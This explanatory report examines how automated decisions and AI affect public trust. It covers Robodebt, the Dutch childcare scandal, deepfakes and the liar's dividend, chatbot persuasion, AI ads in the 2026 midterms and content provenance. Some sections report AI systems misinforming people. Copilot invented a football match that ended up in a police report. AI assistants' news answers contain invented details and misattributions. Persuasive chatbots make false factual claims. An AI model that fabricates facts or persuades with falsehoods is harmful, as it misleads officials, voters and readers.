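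Trust also hasn't declined everywhere. In Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions*, median confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago, and confidence in national governments is about the same. People in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly, but confidence in courts has risen in democracies too. Online services and automated decisions have spread through most of the world in that time. If they were enough to destroy trust, it should have fallen in more places.

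The OECD's trust figures for Australia and the Netherlands cannot isolate the effect of each country's welfare scandal. Trust in Australia's national government rose between 2021 and 2023, while a Royal Commission was exposing the scandal there, and rose a little more by 2025. In the Netherlands it fell by the same amount in each period, after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the government. The inquiry may have helped restore trust in Australia, and the broken benefits system may have damaged it in the Netherlands, but Australians also elected a new government in 2022, and many Dutch people had other worries, above all immigration.

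To isolate one system's effect on trust, researchers would need to compare people it had harmed with similar people it hadn't, both before and after the error. National averages don't allow that comparison, so they can't be used to measure how either scandal affected trust.

### What automation changes

Suppose many officials decide 1,000 claims between them and get 2% wrong. Their 20 mistakes probably have different causes, such as misreading a date or mixing up two people with the same name. If software decides a million claims with the same error rate, it makes 20,000 mistakes, and they may all come from one rule.

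Mistakes with a shared cause can also be concentrated in one group of people. If all 20,000 mistakes affect the 100,000 claimants with irregular jobs, the error rate is 20% for them and zero for everyone else. The overall accuracy of 98% is then correct, but it doesn't match the accuracy for either group.

Trust probably also depends on how concentrated the errors are in one group. If errors strike 2% of claimants at random, a casual worker who knows ten other claimants has about an 18% chance of knowing at least one who received a wrong decision. If all ten are casual workers and each faces a 20% error rate, the chance is about 89%. She then has good reason to distrust the office, while a claimant with a steady job may never hear of a problem.

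Automation has an advantage here, because a single correction can fix all 20,000 cases, but someone first has to notice the pattern. If 5% of the people affected appeal, the appeals body receives 1,000 cases, which should be more than enough to reveal it. The pattern can still stay hidden if different tribunal members hear the appeals one at a time and nobody compares the results.

### Robodebt: how the averaging rule worked

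Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the agency cuts the payment for that fortnight once earnings pass a threshold, as the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using an automated process to look for people who had reported too little. Australians came to call it Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out its steps:

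1. Take the person's employment income for the whole year from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person can't, demand repayment of the supposed excess.

The rule gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. In an invented example, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. Three people each earn A$26,000 in a year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, and all report their earnings correctly.

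| When the person worked | Fortnights on benefits | Reported income in each of those fortnights | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year, for A$1,000 a fortnight | 26 | A$1,000 | None |
| The second half of the year only, for A$2,000 a fortnight | 13 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| The last six fortnights only, for about A$4,333 a fortnight | 20 | A$0 | A$8,500 |

For the second person, the software counts earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. That income would have cut each payment by half of A$850, or A$425, so over 13 fortnights the software calculates a debt of A$5,525, although the person owes nothing. A shorter period of work produces a larger false debt because the person spent more fortnights on benefits.

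Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have such incomes because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The mistakes therefore repeatedly affected the same kinds of people.

Better programming couldn't have fixed this, because a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money. The agency had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Robodebt applied it on a large scale and left recipients to prove they didn't owe the money. Some demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips that were about five years old.

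### How the warnings failed

Legal advice inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The scheme ended only in late 2019, about five years later. In between, several people and bodies had a chance to stop it:

- In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the proposal before it mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.
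- By the end of 2016 critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that", according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.
- In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it after a pause.
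- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, as noted in Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme carried on.

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, who had received one of the demands, went to the Federal Court, partly to prove more broadly that the scheme was unlawful. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The government abandoned the method soon afterwards.

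The Ombudsman's investigation shows how a safeguard can make matters worse. Its 2017 conclusion gave readers good reason to think an independent body had checked the scheme. But in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared four other people, and it didn't refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

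The tribunal's decisions were right but had little effect outside each case. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing important first-instance decisions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

The New Daily (2023) reported that the agency wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled all debts based on averaging. The settlement provided refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. These payments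 total roughly A$1.3 billion.

Robodebt involved no AI in any ordinary sense. Its averaging needed only a division and a subtraction, and anyone with a calculator could have found the flaw. A model that weighed hundreds of factors might have been more accurate, but outsiders would have found it much harder to show what was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and staff looked more closely at those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality in this system was discriminatory.

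The worst damage came from the recovery policy, not from a high score alone. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A hypothetical family receives €10,000 and has to contribute €1,000, but has receipts for only €800. Under a proportionate policy, the authority might reclaim €2,000, a fifth of the benefit. Under the Dutch policy, it could reclaim all €10,000, and many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros over several years.

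Dutch officials also failed to act on warnings for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate them. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing recoveries. Australia's tribunal members had often reached the right result without changing the policy, but the Dutch judges endorsed the policy itself, so even a well-informed parent with a good lawyer would probably have lost.

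In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all played a part in violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) puts the number of wrongly accused families at 26,000. The number entitled to compensation is higher because investigators later found more victims and the government widened the scheme. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, or about €1.2 billion in total before any payments for larger losses.

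The AI system influenced whom officials investigated, but people wrote and enforced the recovery rule, so the OECD overstates the software's role when it attributes the accusations to the system. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it selected would have faced the same debts they could not repay. The discriminatory selection was still a serious harm in itself, and it gave some groups much more reason than others to distrust the state.

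### An invented football match

Newer systems can also give officials false information. In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the committee an intelligence report mentioning an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford told members of Parliament that his force didn't use AI for such work and blamed a Google search for an error. In January 2026 he wrote to the Home Affairs Committee to correct his evidence, saying the error had come from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and he retired within days.

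The invented match was only part of the force's case for a ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the evidence and concluded that the force had looked for information to support a ban it already favoured. An officer looking for such support would have had little reason to check an answer that provided it.

Guildford's mistaken evidence to Parliament may have damaged trust in the force more than the match did. People can forgive an error of competence fairly easily if the organisation admits it. But when a police chief doesn't know how his own force obtained its evidence, people have to wonder what else he has got wrong.

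### Whether one failure discredits other systems

People seem to treat one machine's mistake as a sign that others will fail, more than they do with one official's mistake. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, in areas such as benefits and law enforcement. Participants learned that an AI system or a person working for the government had failed, then judged how likely another system or person was to fail. They generalised more from the AI failures than from the human ones.

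Longoni and her colleagues found that participants took a fault in one AI system as evidence about the rest because they saw AI systems as more alike than people are, not because they disliked algorithms in general.

Later evidence is mixed. In *The AI Double Standard*, Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis (2024) told participants about immoral behaviour by an AI or human assistant. In the first experiment, with 720 people, attitudes towards the assistant's whole group worsened about equally for both. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the effect persisted only for AI. The second result supports the idea that people see AI systems as interchangeable, but the study concerned immoral behaviour by assistants rather than errors by governments, so it isn't a direct replication.

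People sometimes have good reason to generalise from one system's failure to another. If two agencies buy the same model, a fault in one agency's system is good evidence about the other's, and Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But Robodebt's failure is almost no evidence about whether a hospital's scheduling software works. Most people can't find out which systems share a supplier or a method, so they have to guess whether a failure in one is relevant to another.

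Participants in these experiments gave their judgements shortly after reading about a failure, so the results don't show whether the suspicion lasts or whether people act on it, for example by refusing to use an online service. The OECD found that governments expected public resistance in almost half of the AI projects it reviewed, and thought earlier scandals had sometimes contributed.

Many people are already suspicious of government use of AI. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 43% were confident that it would improve services, but only 35% expected it to treat people fairly and 34% expected openness about its use. More than a third weren't confident of any of the six benefits the survey listed. In Britain, 41% of respondents to a poll for the innovation charity Nesta thought AI was dangerous and had no place in the public sector (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low,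 survey warns*).

### When automation raises trust

Software can be faster than an official and more likely to treat identical claims alike, and people sometimes prefer it. In *In AI we trust?*, Theo Araujo, Natali Helberger and colleagues (2020) presented 958 people in the Netherlands with decisions in areas such as health and justice. Many were worried about automated decisions in general, but they often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as those of human experts, or higher. The experiment did not measure opinions of the institutions behind the decisions.

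The OECD sees better service as the most direct way for AI to raise trust. In its survey, satisfaction with administrative services was associated with trust that was 5.4 percentage points higher in the civil service and 4.1 points higher in local government. The link with trust in national government was weaker. Part of the association may run the other way, since people who already trust the civil service may judge its work more kindly.

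The Greek government has sharply cut waiting times, including for new pensions, by putting services online. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of recent users satisfied with the speed of service rose by four percentage points, but trust in the national government fell. Faster service doesn't guarantee more trust, although trust might have fallen further without the improvements, and the OECD thinks public opinion may lag behind them.

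Consistency is an even less reliable advantage, because consistent software is fair only if its rule suits everyone it applies to. Robodebt treated everyone's income in exactly the same way, including the income of people the rule didn't suit.

### Whether AI weakens institutions when it works

The failures described so far each involved an identifiable error. But Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI damages courts, universities and the press even when it works as intended. They say people maintain an institution's norms and roles by passing them on as they work together.

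They argue that AI weakens this process in three ways. First, it erodes expertise, because people who hand tasks to a machine no longer learn to do them. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how even accurate AI can do this. A junior lawyer who always gets a good summary from software may never learn to read a difficult judgment.

AI cuts short the reflection and disagreement that some decisions ought to involve. An official who has to sign a doubtful order can object, and her objection may lead the institution to change course. If software produces the order instead, the institution loses that opportunity.

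Third, it isolates people. If students, reporters and citizens deal with machines instead of each other, they may lose the habits of cooperation that institutions depend on. Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". But the full argument is conditional. A passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) predicts that institutions will collapse "without rules" to limit the spread of AI.

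Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey leave out a baseline, an objection he raises in an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* He thinks they compare institutions that use AI with an ideal version of them, when real courts are often slow and too expensive for most people. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI advice is usually no advice.

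Perlman is right that a claim about damage needs a baseline, and Robodebt has one. Before 2015, officials used the same method rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Automation made things much worse compared with that practice, not just with an ideal welfare office. This doesn't settle what AI does in general, but it shows that his objection can be answered case by case.

The evidence for the three steps varies widely. Some evidence supports the loss of expertise. In a Polish study, endoscopists working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their centres had introduced it than before. But that study concerned individual skill, and an institution could respond by making its staff practise.

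Robodebt supports the second step only in part. Automation removed the person who might have looked at a student's payslips and seen that no debt existed. But lawyers objected before the scheme began, and officials kept those objections from the cabinet. Including people in a hierarchy makes it possible for dissent to be heard, but doesn't guarantee it.

The third step is the weakest as an account of public bodies. Paul Horwitz, a law professor who reviewed both papers for Jotwell (2026), calls the charge of isolation probably the most indisputable. But evidence that heavy chatbot users become lonelier would not show that they also stop obeying courts or believing newspapers. Gallup's worldwide figures show no general collapse in confidence so far, though one could still happen over a generation.

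Horwitz doubts that AI started the decline Hartzog and Silbey describe. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He also suggests that the dispute is partly about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each use, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the possible loss too grave and permanent to risk.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when a machine helps to decide, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Such a body could have found Robodebt's income-averaging error quickly if officials had shown it the actual rule. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle,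 in November 2023.

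## How fabricated evidence weakens trust in real evidence

A person who received a false Robodebt demand could dispute it with old payslips. That works only if officials accept that payslips are usually genuine, and courts, newspapers and voters rely on a similar assumption about photographs and recordings. AI has made convincing fakes much cheaper to make. If fakes become common enough, genuine recordings will be less convincing than they used to be, even to people who have never been fooled by a fake.

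### Deception, doubt and the liar's dividend

Synthetic media can do harm in three ways, which people often confuse:

- Deception: people believe a fake. Voters hear a forged recording of an election official and conclude that she rigged the count.
- Doubt: people disbelieve something real. An official publishes a genuine video of the count, and voters assume that someone generated it.
- The liar's dividend: a guilty person dismisses real evidence as fake. An official who did rig the count claims that the recording of her doing it is a deepfake.

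The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. In September 2025, a video seemed to show someone throwing objects from a White House window. Donald Trump said it was probably generated by AI, although his staff had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

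A fake must be convincing to deceive people, but they can doubt real evidence simply because they know convincing fakes exist. A liar can exploit that doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, even if no one has fabricated anything. Warning people about deepfakes may therefore protect them from deception but also make them doubt real recordings.

### How much a recording proves

Suppose a newspaper accuses a mayor of taking a bribe, and the evidence apart from any recording makes guilt and innocence equally likely. If she is guilty, there is a 20% chance that a real recording surfaces. Whether or not she is guilty, there is also a probability f that someone releases a fake, which viewers can't tell from a real recording.

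If she is innocent, a recording appears only if someone fakes one, which has probability f. If she is guilty, the chance that at least one recording appears is 1 − 0.8(1 − f). Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect, then says

P(guilty | recording) = [1 − 0.8(1 − f)] / ([1 − 0.8(1 − f)] + f)

When fakes appear 0.2% of the time, the probability that a mayor who appears in a recording is guilty is 0.2016/(0.2016 + 0.002), or about 99%. When they appear 10% of the time, it is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.1), or about 74%. Among 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent mayors, about 202 guilty and 2 innocent mayors appear in recordings in the first case, and 280 guilty and 100 innocent in the second. Real recordings are equally common in both cases, but in the second, about a quarter of the mayors who appear in recordings are innocent.

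Viewers don't know f, so they have to guess it, and they can guess wrong in either direction:

| | Viewers assume fakes are rare (0.2%) | Viewers assume fakes are common (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 99% sure, correctly | 74% sure, when they should be 99% sure |
| Fakes are common | 99% sure, when they should be 74% sure | 74% sure, correctly |

Deception belongs in the bottom left cell and unwarranted doubt in the top right. The bottom right cell is also a harm because the public has lost a good way of finding out which mayors take bribes, even though nobody has made a mistake.

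Source checks can restore the difference. A newsroom can ask who filmed the recording, obtain the original file and compare it with other footage. Suppose 95% of genuine recordings and 2% of fakes pass the check. The chance that a fake appears and also passes is 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, the same as at the start of the example, and a recording that passes again makes guilt about 99% likely. If no recording that surfaces passes, the probability of guilt is about 47%, little different from having no recording. The 5% of genuine recordings that fail therefore lose almost all their value as evidence. That share could be much higher for recordings from whistleblowers, who often have to hide where a file came from.

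A denial should barely change a viewer's belief that the mayor is guilty. If innocent mayors always call the recording a fake and 80% of guilty ones do, a viewer who was 99.0% sure of guilt should drop to 98.8%. A guilty mayor gains much more if the denial persuades viewers that fakes are common, since that moves them from the left column of the table to the right column.

### Experiments on denial

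Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses. In some responses, the politician claimed there was so much misinformation that nobody could know what was true. In others, the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally.

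Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than staying silent or apologising. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. They didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

The result for video is reassuring only if it still holds. Schiff and her colleagues ran the experiments before realistic AI video was easy to make and widely available, when most viewers could reasonably assume that a video of a politician speaking was real. In the mayor's example, this means participants probably thought f was tiny for video and larger for text. If people now think video is as easy to invent as text, denials may work equally well against both. Repeating the experiment would be more useful than further debate.

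### Experiments on doubt and warnings

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran on its readers. The newspaper showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The researchers then tracked what readers did on the newspaper's website, which most studies of trust can't do.

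The treatment made readers more worried about misinformation and less trusting of news, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which had done nothing wrong. Worry rose by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, equivalent to a move from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Yet their daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months the treated group had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers. The researchers put this at about a third fewer cancellations, which implies that roughly 22 in every 1,000 subscribers left instead of 33. They argue that a reliable source becomes more valuable when people can't trust what they see. That seems right for people who already pay for a serious newspaper, but people without such a source may become more suspicious of everything.

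Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot fake videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

A specific warning avoids this problem because it concerns only one video, but the video may still influence people who believe the warning. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing. They told some participants beforehand that the video was fake. Many of these participants still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

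### Persuasion without forgery

AI can also change political opinions without faking a recording. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people in three countries talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate before a national election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, around ten points. The researchers estimated that the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of the advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

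The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering facts and evidence, some of it false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied this kind of persuasion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), which covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

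But the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters have no reason to spend ten minutes debating with a campaign's chatbot. In *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of reaching people. In experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, an effect well below Lin and colleagues' American estimate. They put the cost at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for traditional methods, but thought traditional campaigning was still much easier to expand. On those figures, AI makes campaigning somewhat cheaper but falls far short of giving campaigns control over an electorate.

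### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI-made political advertisements appeared regularly on television and social media. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers find these advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having student coders look for AI visuals (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

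| Count | Advertisements | Spending | With an AI disclaimer | From Republicans or their allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% | 70% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

The disclaimer and party figures for May come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October row comes from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). After the election, the group raised its spending estimate to at least $187 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts this at more than 3,000 times the group's figure for the 2024 cycle, which was less than $50,000.

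The multiple is so large mainly because the starting figure was almost zero. Campaigns and their allies spent $12.06 billion on advertising over the whole cycle, according to Digiday's *The midterm elections offer a window into media buying for ’28*, so the advertisements Wesleyan identified are about 1.6% of the total. The true share is higher, because the researchers can't spot every use of AI.

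Republican sponsors paid for more than 90% of the $187 million, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Deck instead gives 90% as the share of advertisements. The figure seems more likely to be the share of spending, which was already 88% in October, when the share of advertisements was 81%.

#### What the advertisements showed

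An advertisement can be made with AI without being deceptive. In its coverage of the Texas Senate race, PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI advertisements mocking the Democrat James Talarico. One shows an invented scene in which a lifelike Talarico talks about reckoning with his whiteness and masculinity while a woman hurries three children past him.

Other advertisements were obvious fantasy. One showed a Trojan horse full of Democrats in bronze armour, and another showed a fake Anthony Fauci running around a state fair with a giant syringe. Some campaigns used AI only to touch up images. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), by researchers from the Wesleyan group, mentions an advertisement from a candidate for governor of Oklahoma that discloses the use of AI but doesn't specify what the AI did, so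 viewers can't tell from the disclaimer whether the events happened.

The hardest advertisements to classify mix real and invented material. A video from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee depicted Talarico reading out tweets he had written, then adding comments he never made. Someone who looked up the tweets would find them and might believe the invented comments were real too.

#### Disclosure laws

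About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising, though not all of them require a disclaimer. In the September count, 29% of AI advertisements in states with disclosure laws carried a disclaimer, compared with 32% in states without them, according to Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. The three-point gap means little with so few advertisements, but the laws clearly hadn't made disclaimers the norm.

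Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group and made the comparison, warned that some of the advertisements fell outside their state's law. Tennessee's law, for example, applies only to deepfakes that impersonate candidates, and some laws may have taken effect after an advertisement aired. Texas bans deceptive deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so its law didn't cover the Talarico advertisements, which aired in the spring. Enforcement has also been slow. OPB (2026) reported that Oregon was still investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who had posted many AI videos, after he lost his primary.

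The fall in disclosure from 48% to 27% may be partly due to the researchers getting better at spotting advertisements without disclaimers. Even 27% could be too high, because searching for disclaimers misses advertisements that lack them.

#### Whether the advertisements changed anything

The strategists NHPR interviewed thought the advertisements hadn't swayed voters. One, the Democrat Basil Smikle, thought many were too absurd to persuade anyone. A Texas programmer, Ryan Leverenz, remembered thinking some were clearly fake but couldn't remember what was in them. The election results can't confirm the strategists' opinions. Talarico beat Ken Paxton, but Democrats did well across the country, and nobody knows what the margin would have been without the advertisements.

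Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, saw little evidence that AI political advertisements influence how people vote, and thought they could backfire on whoever made them, according to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*. The advertisements may still have an effect, and there appears to be no published study of whether they changed turnout. Researchers could measure that if a campaign ran them in randomly chosen places.

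There is better evidence about confidence in the result. The University of California San Diego surveyed 3,430 adults between 9 and 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026) compares the answers with those from before the vote:

| | Expected a free and fair election | Thought it had been one |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | About two-thirds |
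| Democrats | 55% | 93% |
| Independents | 43% | 66% |
| Republicans | 55% | 46% |

Confidence therefore rose in the weeks when AI advertising was heaviest. A second survey, by an advocacy group, also found confidence at its highest since the 2024 election (States United Democracy Center's *Survey*). These findings rule out a general collapse of trust, but the advertisements may still have done harm, since confidence might have risen further without them.

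Party explains most of the pattern. Supporters of the losing side usually lose some confidence, and Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (Gotta, 2026) reported that the main sources of distrust before the vote were redistricting, the threat of immigration agents at polling places and Trump's claims of fraud. The agents didn't come, which reassured many Democrats. Only 52% of Republicans trusted the count, against more than 80% after Trump's victory in 2024, according to Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026). But the figure was 22% in a similar poll after the 2020 election, long before anyone could easily make a deepfake of a ballot count. A politician seems able to destroy supporters' trust in an election without AI, by telling them it was rigged.

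In the San Diego centre's polling, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading AI audio or video had affected the election. Since 66% thought the election was free and fair, at least 27% must have held both views if both questions went to the same people. Worry about deepfakes is therefore a poor measure of distrust in elections.

### The case that the danger is overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the main case against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that demand limits the effect of misinformation more than supply does. There has long been far more false content online than anyone could read, and a small minority who already hold strong views consume most of it, so misinformation wouldn't get more attention if people made more of it. They also doubt that realism matters much, since people judge a claim largely by its source and whether it fits what they already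 think.

Fakes are also much older than AI. WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) recounts that Congress tried to ban doctored photographs in 1912, after a conman turned up with one of himself shaking hands with President Taft. A "cheap fake" needs only ordinary editing or a false caption, such as a new date on an old video of a riot. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half had no deceptive purpose, and they thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

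Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025) that a fake video of a political scandal convinced people about as often as the same false story in text or audio. Their experiments used deepfake technology that predates the current generation of tools.

The midterms fit the sceptics' view of deception fairly well, because a huge increase in AI advertising produced no visible change in what the public believed about the result. However, the argument from demand is weaker for advertisements than for websites, because a campaign can pay to show its message to people who never asked for it. The evidence on costs has also changed. According to IBTimes UK, an advertising producer told *The New York Times* that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. We also can't tell from a 2024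 count of deepfakes how common they are two years later.

The sceptics' argument is weaker when applied to doubt, because doubt depends little on demand for misinformation. A juror who has never looked for false content can doubt a genuine recording simply because she has heard that anyone can fake a voice. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP that people coming to doubt everything might be a greater concern than people believing AI advertisements. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment shows that a single demonstration can reduce trust, though the loss was small.

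The history of photography partly supports the sceptics. People kept using photographs as evidence after 1912, mostly because editors and courts learned to ask where a picture came from. Whether that will work again depends on how much time and money it takes to check evidence compared with faking it.

### When AI assistants misreport the news

Some people now meet the news first through an AI assistant, which can change a true report by mistake. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity:

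| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The journalists may have been strict, because they knew which assistant had produced each answer and work for organisations that compete with AI for readers. But identifying outdated facts and invented quotations requires little subjective judgment.

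The assistants were improving. In the BBC's earlier test, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% of the BBC's share of answers in the larger study. Both figures describe models from 2025 and probably overstate the errors of current ones. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested chatbots on election falsehoods between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories such as rigged voting machines. However, rejecting a famous falsehood is easier than summarising the morning's news, so this result isn't a true update of the EBU's figures.

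If an AI assistant attributes a false claim to a newspaper that never made it, readers who later learn that the claim is false may blame the newspaper and trust it less. BBC audience research found that people hold news organisations partly responsible for such mistakes.

Voters' use of AI for election information is growing faster than their trust in it. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* describes an American survey in which only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information, but one voter in five planned to use it to research a race. Twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary, which many of them presumably hadn't asked for. Consultants from both parties now advise candidates on how to influence the models' answers about them.

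### Provenance, labels and detection

A provenance record shows where a file came from. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera or editing program that saves a picture computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. If someone later changes even one pixel, a code computed from the changed file will no longer match the signed one.

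The record proves only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, so a genuine photograph of a staged scene can have a valid record. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and many platforms remove it too. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with its credentials intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open.

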